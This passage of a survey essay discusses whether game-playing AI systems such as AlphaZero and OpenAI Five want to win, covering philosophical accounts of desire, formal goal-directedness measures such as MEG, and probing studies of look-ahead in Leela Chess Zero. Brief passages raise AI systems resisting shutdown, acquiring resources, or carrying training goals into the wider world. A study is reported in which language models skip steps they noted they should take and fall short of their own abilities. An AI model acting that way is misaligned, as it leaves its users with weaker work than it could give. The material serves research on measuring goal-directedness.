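2. A desire can produce only desires that are relevant to it, and these are no more productive than the original. Wanting a winning position can lead AlphaZero to want the pawn on d3, but wanting the pawn on d3 can't lead it to want a winning position.
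3. An agent whose desires are all unproductive will therefore stay specialised, however much it learns.

An AI that wanted paper clips could come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it thought winning would get it more of them, but AlphaZero would never start wanting paper clips, no matter how good it became at chess.

One of several objections that Jebari and Lundborg consider comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In his example, a computer learns to guide a character through a maze to save sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the computer acquires a desire to stay alive, since a dead character saves no sheep. Jebari and Lundborg answer that the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down gets the highest score, and that it wouldn't avoid a new kind of predator. This prediction about its behaviour could prove right or wrong, depending on how much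 the mazes and predators varied in training.

Jebari and Lundborg consider evolution as a possible counterexample, because it began with very simple organisms and ended with animals that have productive desires. They reply that natural selection acted on those organisms from outside, as a programmer does. They also discuss machines that work in the physical world, such as an automatic lawn mower that learns that sticks get in its way and might come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They think this overestimates how productive such a machine's desires are to begin with. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its actual desires are more like wanting to turn at a random angle whenever it bumps into something.

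They take one danger more seriously. A machine that wanted to turn iron ore into pig iron, but knew very little, might pass for a specialised tool and become dangerous only when it learned there was ore under people's houses. They doubt anyone would build such a machine by mistake, though they don't try to defend this fully.

The claim that AlphaZero lacks a desire to win matches is harder to establish than it looks. On a dispositional definition of desire, AlphaZero has that desire if it is disposed to do whatever it believes would lead to winning matches. The only actions it has anything like beliefs about are chess moves, and a desire to win matches would usually lead it to choose the same moves as a desire for a winning position. Its failure to invite anyone to play is therefore consistent with either desire. There are decent reasons to ascribe only the narrower desire for a winning position.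 It explains AlphaZero's play equally well while assuming less, and nothing in training favoured the wider desire. These reasons support caution about what to ascribe, but they don't settle what AlphaZero would do with "adequate beliefs about the world", since a system with such beliefs would have to be very different from AlphaZero.

An invitation to play wouldn't prove much by itself either. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* imagines connecting AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, to an Amazon Echo speaker and a camera so that it could identify passers-by by name and ask them for a game. That would be easy to arrange, but the author can't see what it would mean for the computer to want to play, and asks how it would decide between playing Go and looking at flowers. On Jebari and Lundborg's definition, too, a scripted invitation wouldn't reveal a desire unless the system issued it because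 it expected that doing so would lead to a win.

### Where a new desire could come from

Critics of this argument object first to the claim that a thermostat has desires. Saying that it desires to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its design, so they would rather say that it has no desires. They add that if narrow dispositions count as desires, a rock desires to behave like a rock. Jebari and Lundborg can call AlphaZero superintelligent because they count a system as superintelligent whenever it outdoes humans at getting what it desires. The critics reply that the rock would then be superintelligent too, because it is better than people at staying still.

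The critics admit that this is partly a dispute about words. The case for saying that the thermostat or the vacuum cleaner wants something is weak, but saying that AlphaZero wants a winning position helps people predict its moves, since almost nobody could predict them by working through the program.

The more serious objection is that agents can get new desires in two ways, and the argument covers only one. Sometimes an agent reasons from an old desire to a new one that serves it, as the rabbit does with the salad. But modifying an agent can also give it a new desire. A network with random parameters doesn't want to win at the strategy video game StarCraft. After training it does, in whatever sense such systems want anything, and it didn't acquire that desire by reasoning from an earlier one.

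Jebari and Lundborg claim that an agent that starts without desires can't acquire them through its own workings, but they allow for desires that come from outside, from a programmer or from natural selection. Whether training counts as outside depends on which parts of the same machine we call the agent. If the agent is just the policy, then the training algorithm is an external influence, and their claim is true but rules out very little, because developers produce nearly all such systems by training. If the agent also includes the algorithm that updates the policy, then it starts without desires and acquires some through its own workings, contrary to their claim.

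Their conclusion holds for AlphaZero during matches, because no training takes place then and its dispositions don't change. The conclusion is less secure for training, during which AlphaZero went from random moves to play that people naturally describe as wanting to win. More training of the same kind would still give AlphaZero no reason to care about matches, since DeepMind scored every game separately. A different reward or longer episodes might produce something else from a similar network, and developers can't use the distinction between productive and unproductive desires to predict when that will happen. Another critic makes a related point, that the argument offers no way to recognise an iron ore machine before it acts.

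### Six abilities instead of one desire

Some of this disagreement comes from treating goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. An alternative proposal breaks it into six abilities, each a matter of degree. It is partly a response to a familiar weakness of simpler definitions, that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. The proposal also distinguishes a system's *design objective*, what its makers selected it to do well, from any goal the system itself has. By its standards, a calculator has none of the six abilities, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little of at least one.

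| Ability | AlphaZero in a match | OpenAI Five in a match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | No sign of it; the search represents the board, not the program | No sign of it; the input describes the hero, not the program |
| Planning: considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | Strong, through tree search | No built-in planning; any would have to be inside the network |
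| Consequentialism: choosing by the value of outcomes | Strong; the search compares estimated results | Clear in the draft, uncertain once play begins |
| Scale: sensitivity to effects that are large or far away in time | One board, until the game ends | One battlefield, with most weight on the next several minutes |
| Coherence: working as a whole towards one plan | Strong; a single estimate ranks all moves | Fairly strong; five copies of one network, trained at the end on a shared reward |
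| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | Strong within the rules | Quick reactions within the rules, though perhaps no plan to adapt |

The entries are judgements, and some of the OpenAI Five column could change if researchers found planning inside the network. Even so, the table shows why people form opposite opinions of AlphaZero. It does well on four of the abilities and has almost none of the other two, which matter most for the behaviour that worries AI safety researchers. A system that doesn't represent itself can't resist being switched off, and one that considers only the current game has no reason to acquire money.

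According to the proposal, OpenAI Five probably has what Dennett calls *competence without comprehension*. It could be very good at achieving its design objective without understanding what that objective is or how its actions help. Insects, for example, contribute to complicated societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, but they don't understand what those instincts are for. OpenAI Five's network does predict who will win, which is at least a small part of understanding the objective. But OpenAI Five uses that prediction only in the draft, so it doesn't show that OpenAI Five destroys a tower because doing so helps it win.

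The same author doesn't expect goals always to stay as narrow as the tasks that produced them. Evolution never selected people for caring about what happens centuries from now, yet some do, because their concepts extend that far. A system with sufficiently general concepts might similarly carry a goal from its training into the wider world. AlphaZero seems unlikely to do this, since it learned only from board positions and results, and any concepts it has are presumably about the board.

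### Desire as reward

The accounts so far connect desire with behaviour or with the choice of actions. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, argues that these connections aren't fundamental. On this view, something is a desire because of its relation to reward, and reward's relation to the signals that drive learning. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* is the best-known statement of this kind of theory. Very roughly, the theory is that to want something is to treat it as a reward, so that getting or missing it changes how one is later disposed to think and act. One attraction of the view is that it allows for wanting things one can't affect, as when people want their team to win a game they are only watching.

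A theory like this seems to fit reinforcement learning well, and Tan thinks it makes desires in machines much less counterintuitive. During AlphaZero's training, unexpected results drive learning, much as unexpected rewards change the activity of dopamine neurons in animals. Jebari and Lundborg discuss whether such a signal resembles pain, and point out that it is narrow. An animal that gets hurt learns to avoid many similar things, while a program "punished" for losing at chess learns only about chess. Someone would have to rewrite its loss function before it could learn Tetris.

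The theory has an odd implication for matches, in which AlphaZero doesn't learn. A sleeping person isn't learning from rewards either, but still has the machinery to do so on waking. DeepMind's engineers ran AlphaZero in matches without its training machinery. If desire requires that machinery, the player in the match wanted nothing, and only the training system as a whole ever wanted to win. People, by contrast, ascribe the desire to the player. This conclusion also conflicts with Drexler's point that a training system doesn't collect rewards for itself.

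A simple version of the theory would give OpenAI Five too many desires, one for each of its 21 rewards and penalties, including an aversion to killing enemy heroes. A defender could reply that only the total matters, but then winning is just one contribution to that total.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward using a model of their environment can do something that deserves to be called acting for reasons. AlphaZero searches in this way, using the rules of the game as its model. OpenAI Five doesn't, except during the draft, so Butlin's distinction separates the two systems. The distinction seems closer than the reward theory to what people ask about when they watch a match, because it concerns how the player chooses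 its moves.

### An end that lasts for one game

If AlphaZero aims at winning, it aims at winning the current game, and that aim no longer applies after checkmate. Similarly, human players often adopt the goal of winning for an evening and then stop caring about it.

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper*, describes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use clubs, because without that restriction there would be no golf. C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art*. Some players want the win itself, or what it brings, such as prize money. Others take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, which Nguyen calls *striving play*. A striving player may refuse to study openings before a game with a friend, since easy wins would spoil the evening, and then try as hard as possible once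 the game begins. The same player may not care about the result later that night.

A person who stops caring about a game once it ends can still have really been trying to win it. So we can't conclude that AlphaZero wants nothing just because each of its games is self-contained. The comparison doesn't establish that AlphaZero wants anything, though, because it differs from a human player in several ways.

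The striving player has reasons for playing and for stopping that come from the rest of their life. Someone absorbed in a game will still leave the table if the kitchen is on fire, and may ease off against a child. Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007) quotes an essay in which Dennett wrote that one remaining difference between the best computer chess and the best human chess was that computers don't know when to accept a draw. He wrote that they can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing. AlphaZero did resign lost games, but only because engineers had added a rule for it, based on their own view of when a game was worth continuing.

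In *Higher Games*, in MIT Technology Review, Dennett compared Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. Kasparov's insight let him skip lines that the computer had to examine one after another, but Dennett didn't think this made his way of choosing a move entirely different. Both also relied on other people's work, Deep Blue on analysis by its designers and Kasparov on generations of players, coaches and books.

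In Suits's account, human players willingly give up more effective ways of getting what they are after. AlphaZero can only make legal moves, so it never faces that choice and doesn't take on the obstacles voluntarily. By Suits's definition, it isn't playing a game, though it may still be trying to reach checkmate.

One could argue that the human's temporary aim counts as an aim only because it is part of a longer life, in which the player had a reason to adopt it and could have a reason to give it up. Without that background, it might be only a habit. But the background seems to explain why someone is trying to win, rather than what the trying consists of. A player who forgot halfway through why they had sat down would still look for the best move in the same way. If comparing moves by how likely they are to win is enough for that player to be trying, it is hard to see why AlphaZero's comparisons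 shouldn't count too. The argument is weaker for OpenAI Five, because it isn't clear that it makes any such comparison.

AlphaZero's disposition to seek a win lasts as long as its parameters and search rule do, and applies to every game it plays. Its aim is therefore not quite temporary, unlike that of the striving player, who adopts the aim at the start of the evening and drops it at the end. But the disposition only ever applies to the game in progress, so it can last for years without leading to a plan that covers two games.

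A person's aim of winning a single game also involves more than AlphaZero's. A human player may pick up a fallen piece, ask the spectators to be quiet, or call an arbiter when the opponent cheats. These actions aren't chess moves, but they serve a win that the player may have forgotten by the next morning. So an aim can be brief and still extend well beyond the board. AlphaZero is narrow because of what it can perceive and do, so its short horizon alone doesn't show that a system trained on short tasks must also be narrow.

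The comparison does not support another common inference, from how hard an engine plays to what it would want outside the game. People who try very hard to win can often be expected to want a rematch, study the game afterwards, or care about their reputation. Those expectations depend on the rest of the person's life, which has no counterpart in AlphaZero. AlphaZero therefore has no ambitions beyond the game, but it also has none of the reasons that lead people to stop putting winning first. Any limit on how far it goes has to come from the moves available to it and from the people who run it.

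## Formal measures of goal-directedness applied to a game

Nobody would say that a chess program plays to win if it moves its knight out and back until its opponent checkmates it. But the program perfectly maximises a utility function, meaning a rule that gives a number to every possible course of events. This function gives 1 to the exact sequence of moves the program made and 0 to every other sequence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that whatever a system did, its utility function could rank that history above all others.

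The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against *coherence arguments*. According to these arguments, capable AI systems will come to act as if they maximise a utility function, because inconsistent preferences would make them lose things they value. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts his reasoning as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still show a pressure towards goal-directedness. But her claim is about how AI systems will tend to develop, and Shah's point still holds when measuring an existing system. A utility function that fits AlphaZero's games is no evidence that AlphaZero has a goal, since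 another one fits the knight-shuffler's games just as well. A useful measure needs some way to rule out trivial fits like these, which exist for any behaviour.

### Devices, agents and rocks

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) measures goal-directedness by comparing two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for it. The observer starts with even odds and updates them according to how probable each kind of explanation makes the observed behaviour. In the general version of the theory, shorter descriptions start with more weight, so a "goal" of making one exact sequence of moves has no advantage over a list of the moves. In the paper's experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with four coloured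 balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation came out over a hundred million times more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation came out about 900 times more probable. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked more like a device at first, but very much like an agent once the researchers allowed agents to change goals midway, so on this account a goal doesn't have to last for a whole episode.

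Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays Go well even without search, though they didn't run the calculation on it or any other game program. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. However, an observer can use the short description to predict particular moves only by working out the best ones. That is easy on a small grid, but in Go it takes a player as strong as the network.

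*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count as an agent a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The paper defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. In its example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes its choice. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A trained network with frozen parameters generally doesn't adapt either, so by this definition it isn't an agent, although the network together with its training process is. OpenAI Five therefore qualifies in training but probably not in a match. AlphaZero is harder to classify because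 its search works out consequences from the rules of the game. Given different rules, it would choose some different moves without retraining, but its network's estimates would still come from the old game.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer about whether an agent is present. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this answer can change for the same situation depending on how the modeller labels the variables. They propose a measure of degree, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which roughly quantifies the intentional stance. Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming that it optimises that function.

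The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a utility function U and the decisions to examine.
2. For every average utility that some player could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Together these policies represent players of every strength who care about U and have no other habits.
3. Among these, find the policy that best predicts the real player, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real player's choices.
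4. Subtract the same figure for a predictor that gives every option an equal probability.

In symbols, if the real player's policy is π,

MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π* ranges over the policies from step 2, d is the option the player chooses given what it can see, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the decisions. E means the average over the real player's behaviour.

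Step 2 includes weak players because a system can pursue a goal and be bad at achieving it. Requiring the policies to be as random as possible keeps the analyst from adding assumptions about how a weak player goes wrong. For a single decision, each of these policies chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β = 0, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better option more reliably. When β is negative, the player favours worse options.

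### A game with one move

Suppose a game consists of a single choice between two moves, one that wins (+1) and one that loses (−1). A player picks the winning move with probability p. The policies from step 2 cover every probability from 0 to 1, so the best predictor is the one that also picks the winning move with probability p. The score is then

MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

For a player who wins 75% of the time, the first two terms come to −0.56, and adding ln 2 ≈ 0.69 gives 0.13.

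| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Always wins | 0.69 |
| Wins 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Wins 75% of the time | 0.13 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always loses | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes either towards some cheese or away from it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

Reading the score as evidence that a player is playing to win rather than moving at random helps explain why it falls from 0.69 to 0.13 for a player who still wins three games out of four. Each move by the perfect player doubles the odds that it is playing to win (e^0.69 = 2). Each move by the 75% player multiplies those odds by only about 1.14 on average, because its losses count against the hypothesis.

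The last row of the table is correct. A player can't lose every time by accident, so constant losing is as good evidence as constant winning that a player chooses its moves for their effect on the result. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any player who does worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity. The sign matters when asking whether a player wants to *win*, because it separates players that aim to win from those that aim to lose.

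They also answer Shah's objection. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which is why the knight-shuffler looked purposeful. So they measure goal-directedness with respect to other variables, such as the result of the game. Chess has only three results, so there are few utility functions to try. The knight-shuffler might get a score for trying to lose, but only a small one, because most other weak play would also lose to a strong opponent.

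### From one move to many games

MEG adds up over decisions, so a perfect player facing forty of these two-way choices scores 27.7. In a chess position with 35 legal moves where only one keeps the win, playing that move adds ln 35, or about 3.6. If 30 of the 35 moves win, playing one of them adds only about 0.15. AlphaZero's moves in an easily won position are therefore hardly any evidence that it is trying to win. Scores from different games aren't comparable, because Dota 2 has far more decisions per game than chess, and a perfect player could score far higher there without being any more intent on winning.

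The formula depends on the player's policy but not on what produces it, so a lookup table with AlphaZero's moves would get the same score as AlphaZero. The table would also count as wanting to win under the predictive reading of "wants to win".

MEG can also measure persistence across games only if the utility function covers several games and the system's decisions can influence later ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any outcome that the decisions can't influence. AlphaZero's moves don't ordinarily influence later games, so its score with respect to later results would be zero regardless of its internal workings.

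A real test could change the one-move game so that the winning move reveals a secret and makes the player lose the next two games, while the losing move leads to winning both. A player who always takes the immediate win scores 0.69 with respect to the current game, and also 0.69 with respect to the total over three games, because it reliably picks the worse option for that total. Only the signed version of the measure separates the two goals, giving +0.69 for the current game and −0.69 for the three-game total.

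Another of their theorems shows why success in single games is such weak evidence of longer goals. If a decision affects some later outcome only through the result of the current game, then the player scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the current result as towards the later outcome. A player who cares about a whole tournament would therefore look just as keen on winning today's game as one who cares about nothing else. The theorem doesn't work in reverse, so a high score for today's game is no evidence about the tournament.

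### What MacDermott and colleagues measured

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player walks from the top left corner to the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment, the player's MEG score with respect to the true reward was 2.4 when it was made to act at random 10% of the time, 0.2 at 50%, and close to zero from 60% upwards.

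In the other experiment, the players were optimal and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score with respect to the true reward was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal grew. Apart from the small rise at the end, this fits the evidence reading, since success is weaker evidence when more policies succeed. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the player, and those scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal player always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its behavior better than the true reward did.

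These were small experiments on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in larger settings. In chess, step 2 would require the expected result of every move at every standard of play, which is harder than solving the game, so any score for AlphaZero would have to rest on estimates. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the start and so end up in different situations. This could happen with two copies of AlphaZero that differed only in their usual opening.

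### Trying and being able

A beginner who tries desperately to win gets a low MEG score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, think that such scores measure capability more than goal-directedness. They propose dividing a system's performance by what it could achieve with full use of its abilities, counting both from a random baseline:

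GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

Suppose that in the one-move game Ann could win up to 80% of the time but wins 74%, while Bob wins 60%, the most he can. Ann's GD is 24/30, or 0.8, and Bob's is 1. But Ann has the higher MEG, about 0.12 to Bob's 0.02.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on building towers from three to five blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks, and another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. To measure each model's ability, the researchers tested it separately on the parts of a task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in these tests.

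Most models fell short of that standard. They all took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to meet the standard.

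The method assumes that a short subtask needs less motivation than a long task, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring for that reason. The measure is useful for systems that can hold back effort, which AlphaZero cannot do. AlphaZero runs the same search whether a position comes from a match or a puzzle book, so its score would be close to 1 almost by construction, as would the lookup table's.

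A system can also fail because it is wrong about its situation, so Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with measurements inside the network in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grid mazes to a goal square, with the whole maze in view. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7×7 grids to 79% on 15×15 grids. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout.

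Keys caused the model more trouble. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect this comes from the model's training, because keys usually mean progress in games. If so, an association learned from other games interfered with the model's pursuit of the goal in this one.

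They also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to reconstruct the maze from the network's activity. The resulting maps were blurry but put the player and the goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than a failure to aim at the goal. That figure probably overstates the support for this explanation a little, since with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will match a blurry map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

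The probes show what information the network contains, but the evidence that the network uses it is weaker. When the researchers replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a different maze, its choices changed only if the replacement was made in all layers at once. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues that researchers should use interventions of this general kind to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of having one.

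### Is there a fact to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's reasons concerns how specifically to state a goal. A tennis player may be trying to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. If she wins quickly and easily, all three descriptions fit. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version a system is directed towards. This problem arose in CliffWorld, where the narrower goal predicted the player's behaviour better than the goal for which the player was optimal.

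They also argue that the measures fail when several agents respond to each other. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Chess is easier to handle because the players take turns and an analyst can treat a particular opponent as part of the environment, although the score then depends on that opponent. Dota 2 is harder because ten heroes act at the same time.

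They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that the networks have no goals inside them. It shows that raw weights are hard to read, whereas Arghal and colleagues could roughly locate the goal square from the activity of a working network.

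Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as rough tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. Defenders of the measures can accept much of the criticism. MacDermott and colleagues already say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a low score may only mean that nobody thought to measure the right one. But once someone has fixed the utility function, the variables and the set of situations, the score no longer depends on who calculates it.

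The problem of grain is also partly empirical, because two descriptions of a goal often imply different actions in some situations, and a program's behaviour there can show which fits better. In Go, "win" and "win by as much as possible" imply different moves when a player is safely ahead. Programs trained only on wins and losses give away points in those positions, so "win" predicts their moves better. By contrast, "win this game" and "win as many games as possible" imply the same move in every position AlphaZero normally meets, so no measure based on its ordinary play could favour one over the other. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice between those two is up to the observer, at least until someone sets up a game in which winning makes later wins less likely.

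## What is found inside game-playing networks

Measures that consider only behaviour can't distinguish AlphaZero's network, playing without search, from a lookup table of the same moves. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine what the network computes between receiving a position and producing a move, and in particular whether its choice depends on computations about later moves.

### Probes and interventions

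A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer.

To test whether a network's activations contain a particular fact about the game, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model, to predict that fact from the activations. They might record the activations for thousands of chess positions, label each position by whether White's king is in danger, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then labels the remaining positions correctly, the activations contain that information. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the answer itself. Researchers also compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw position, or on the activations of a network whose parameters are still random.

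An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the network runs and check whether its choice changes as they predicted. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), swap in activations from another position (*activation patching*), or push them in a chosen direction (*steering*).

Reading a network's activations and changing them can give very different answers. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that predicted where a puzzle-playing agent would walk, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they used the same probe to change the activations, the agent's action changed to match the edit only 7% of the time.

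Interventions also have a weakness, because damaging a network tends to make it play worse, whatever the damaged part was for. An intervention is therefore convincing only when it is small and researchers show that a similar change elsewhere has much less effect.

### Concepts in chess and Hex

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had learned the game without seeing humans play. They tested a broad range of concepts, from whether a side has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the mobility of the pieces and an overall assessment of the position. Conventional chess programs already calculate many of these. The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw position, which suggests that the network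 computes something close to them.

The same team tried to predict the network's value estimate from human concepts alone. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later. Since AlphaZero's search compares moves by this estimate, a half-trained AlphaZero presumably played largely for material, even though its search rule was the same as at the end of training.

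McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes show correlation, not causation. Their findings would also fit a network that recognised an exposed king and produced a stored response to it.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. They tested nine concepts, including the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For each concept, they trained probes on 2,500 boards and compared them with probes for scrambled versions of the same boards. They also built 100 boards on which the opponent attacks the pattern and the program wins only if it replies correctly.

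By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It began to pass the tests with search before the network could pass them alone. Early in training, the search often overrode the network's proposed moves. Later, the network proposed the right moves itself, as expected, since it was trained to imitate the search.

Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program made mistakes on the same boards where the probe failed. Every test of a connecting pattern also involved an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block might explain part of the program's success. Passing the bridge test doesn't require looking ahead, because a beginner can pass it by memorising "if they take one cell, take the other".

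### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Better evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the engine's search. This network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It runs once per position and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

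The researchers wanted positions in which rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation in those positions. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

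In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. Someone who considered only the position right after the knight move would see a lost knight. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the later rook move influences the network's choice of the knight move.

For each puzzle, the researchers generated a slightly different position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, to isolate what Leela does that the weaker network doesn't. Because Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, they could run it on the original puzzle, replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position, and measure how much the probability of the right move fell.

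In the early layers, the square that differed between the two positions mattered most. In the last layers it was g6, where the knight lands. In the layers between, h4 became important, although no piece had moved there yet. Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations in layer 10 on the square where the follow-up move lands reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

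The network moves information between squares through components called *attention heads*. A head has 4,096 weights for each position, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much one square receives from another. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

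Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. Such interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little. One would expect this if the network uses these heads to work out what a rook could do on a square it hasn't reached.

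Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land, given the landing square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions. They don't have a full description of the algorithm. They selected unusual puzzles, and they point out that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. They also followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. The squares of the opponent's reply mattered surprisingly little, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's piece lands on the square the player has just moved to, typically to accept a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

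### Comparing lines, and forgetting solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead in the same network as far as the player's fourth move, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. Cruz also collected 609 positions in which the network gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Disrupting the activations for the follow-up move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. So the network seems to compare lines to some extent, and the later moves affect the comparison.

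The layer-12 head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head matters more in other lines. A network could need special machinery for checkmate without treating it as an aim, because checkmate depends on particular details, such as whether the king has an escape square. The difference between the heads is therefore not clear evidence that the network represents winning.

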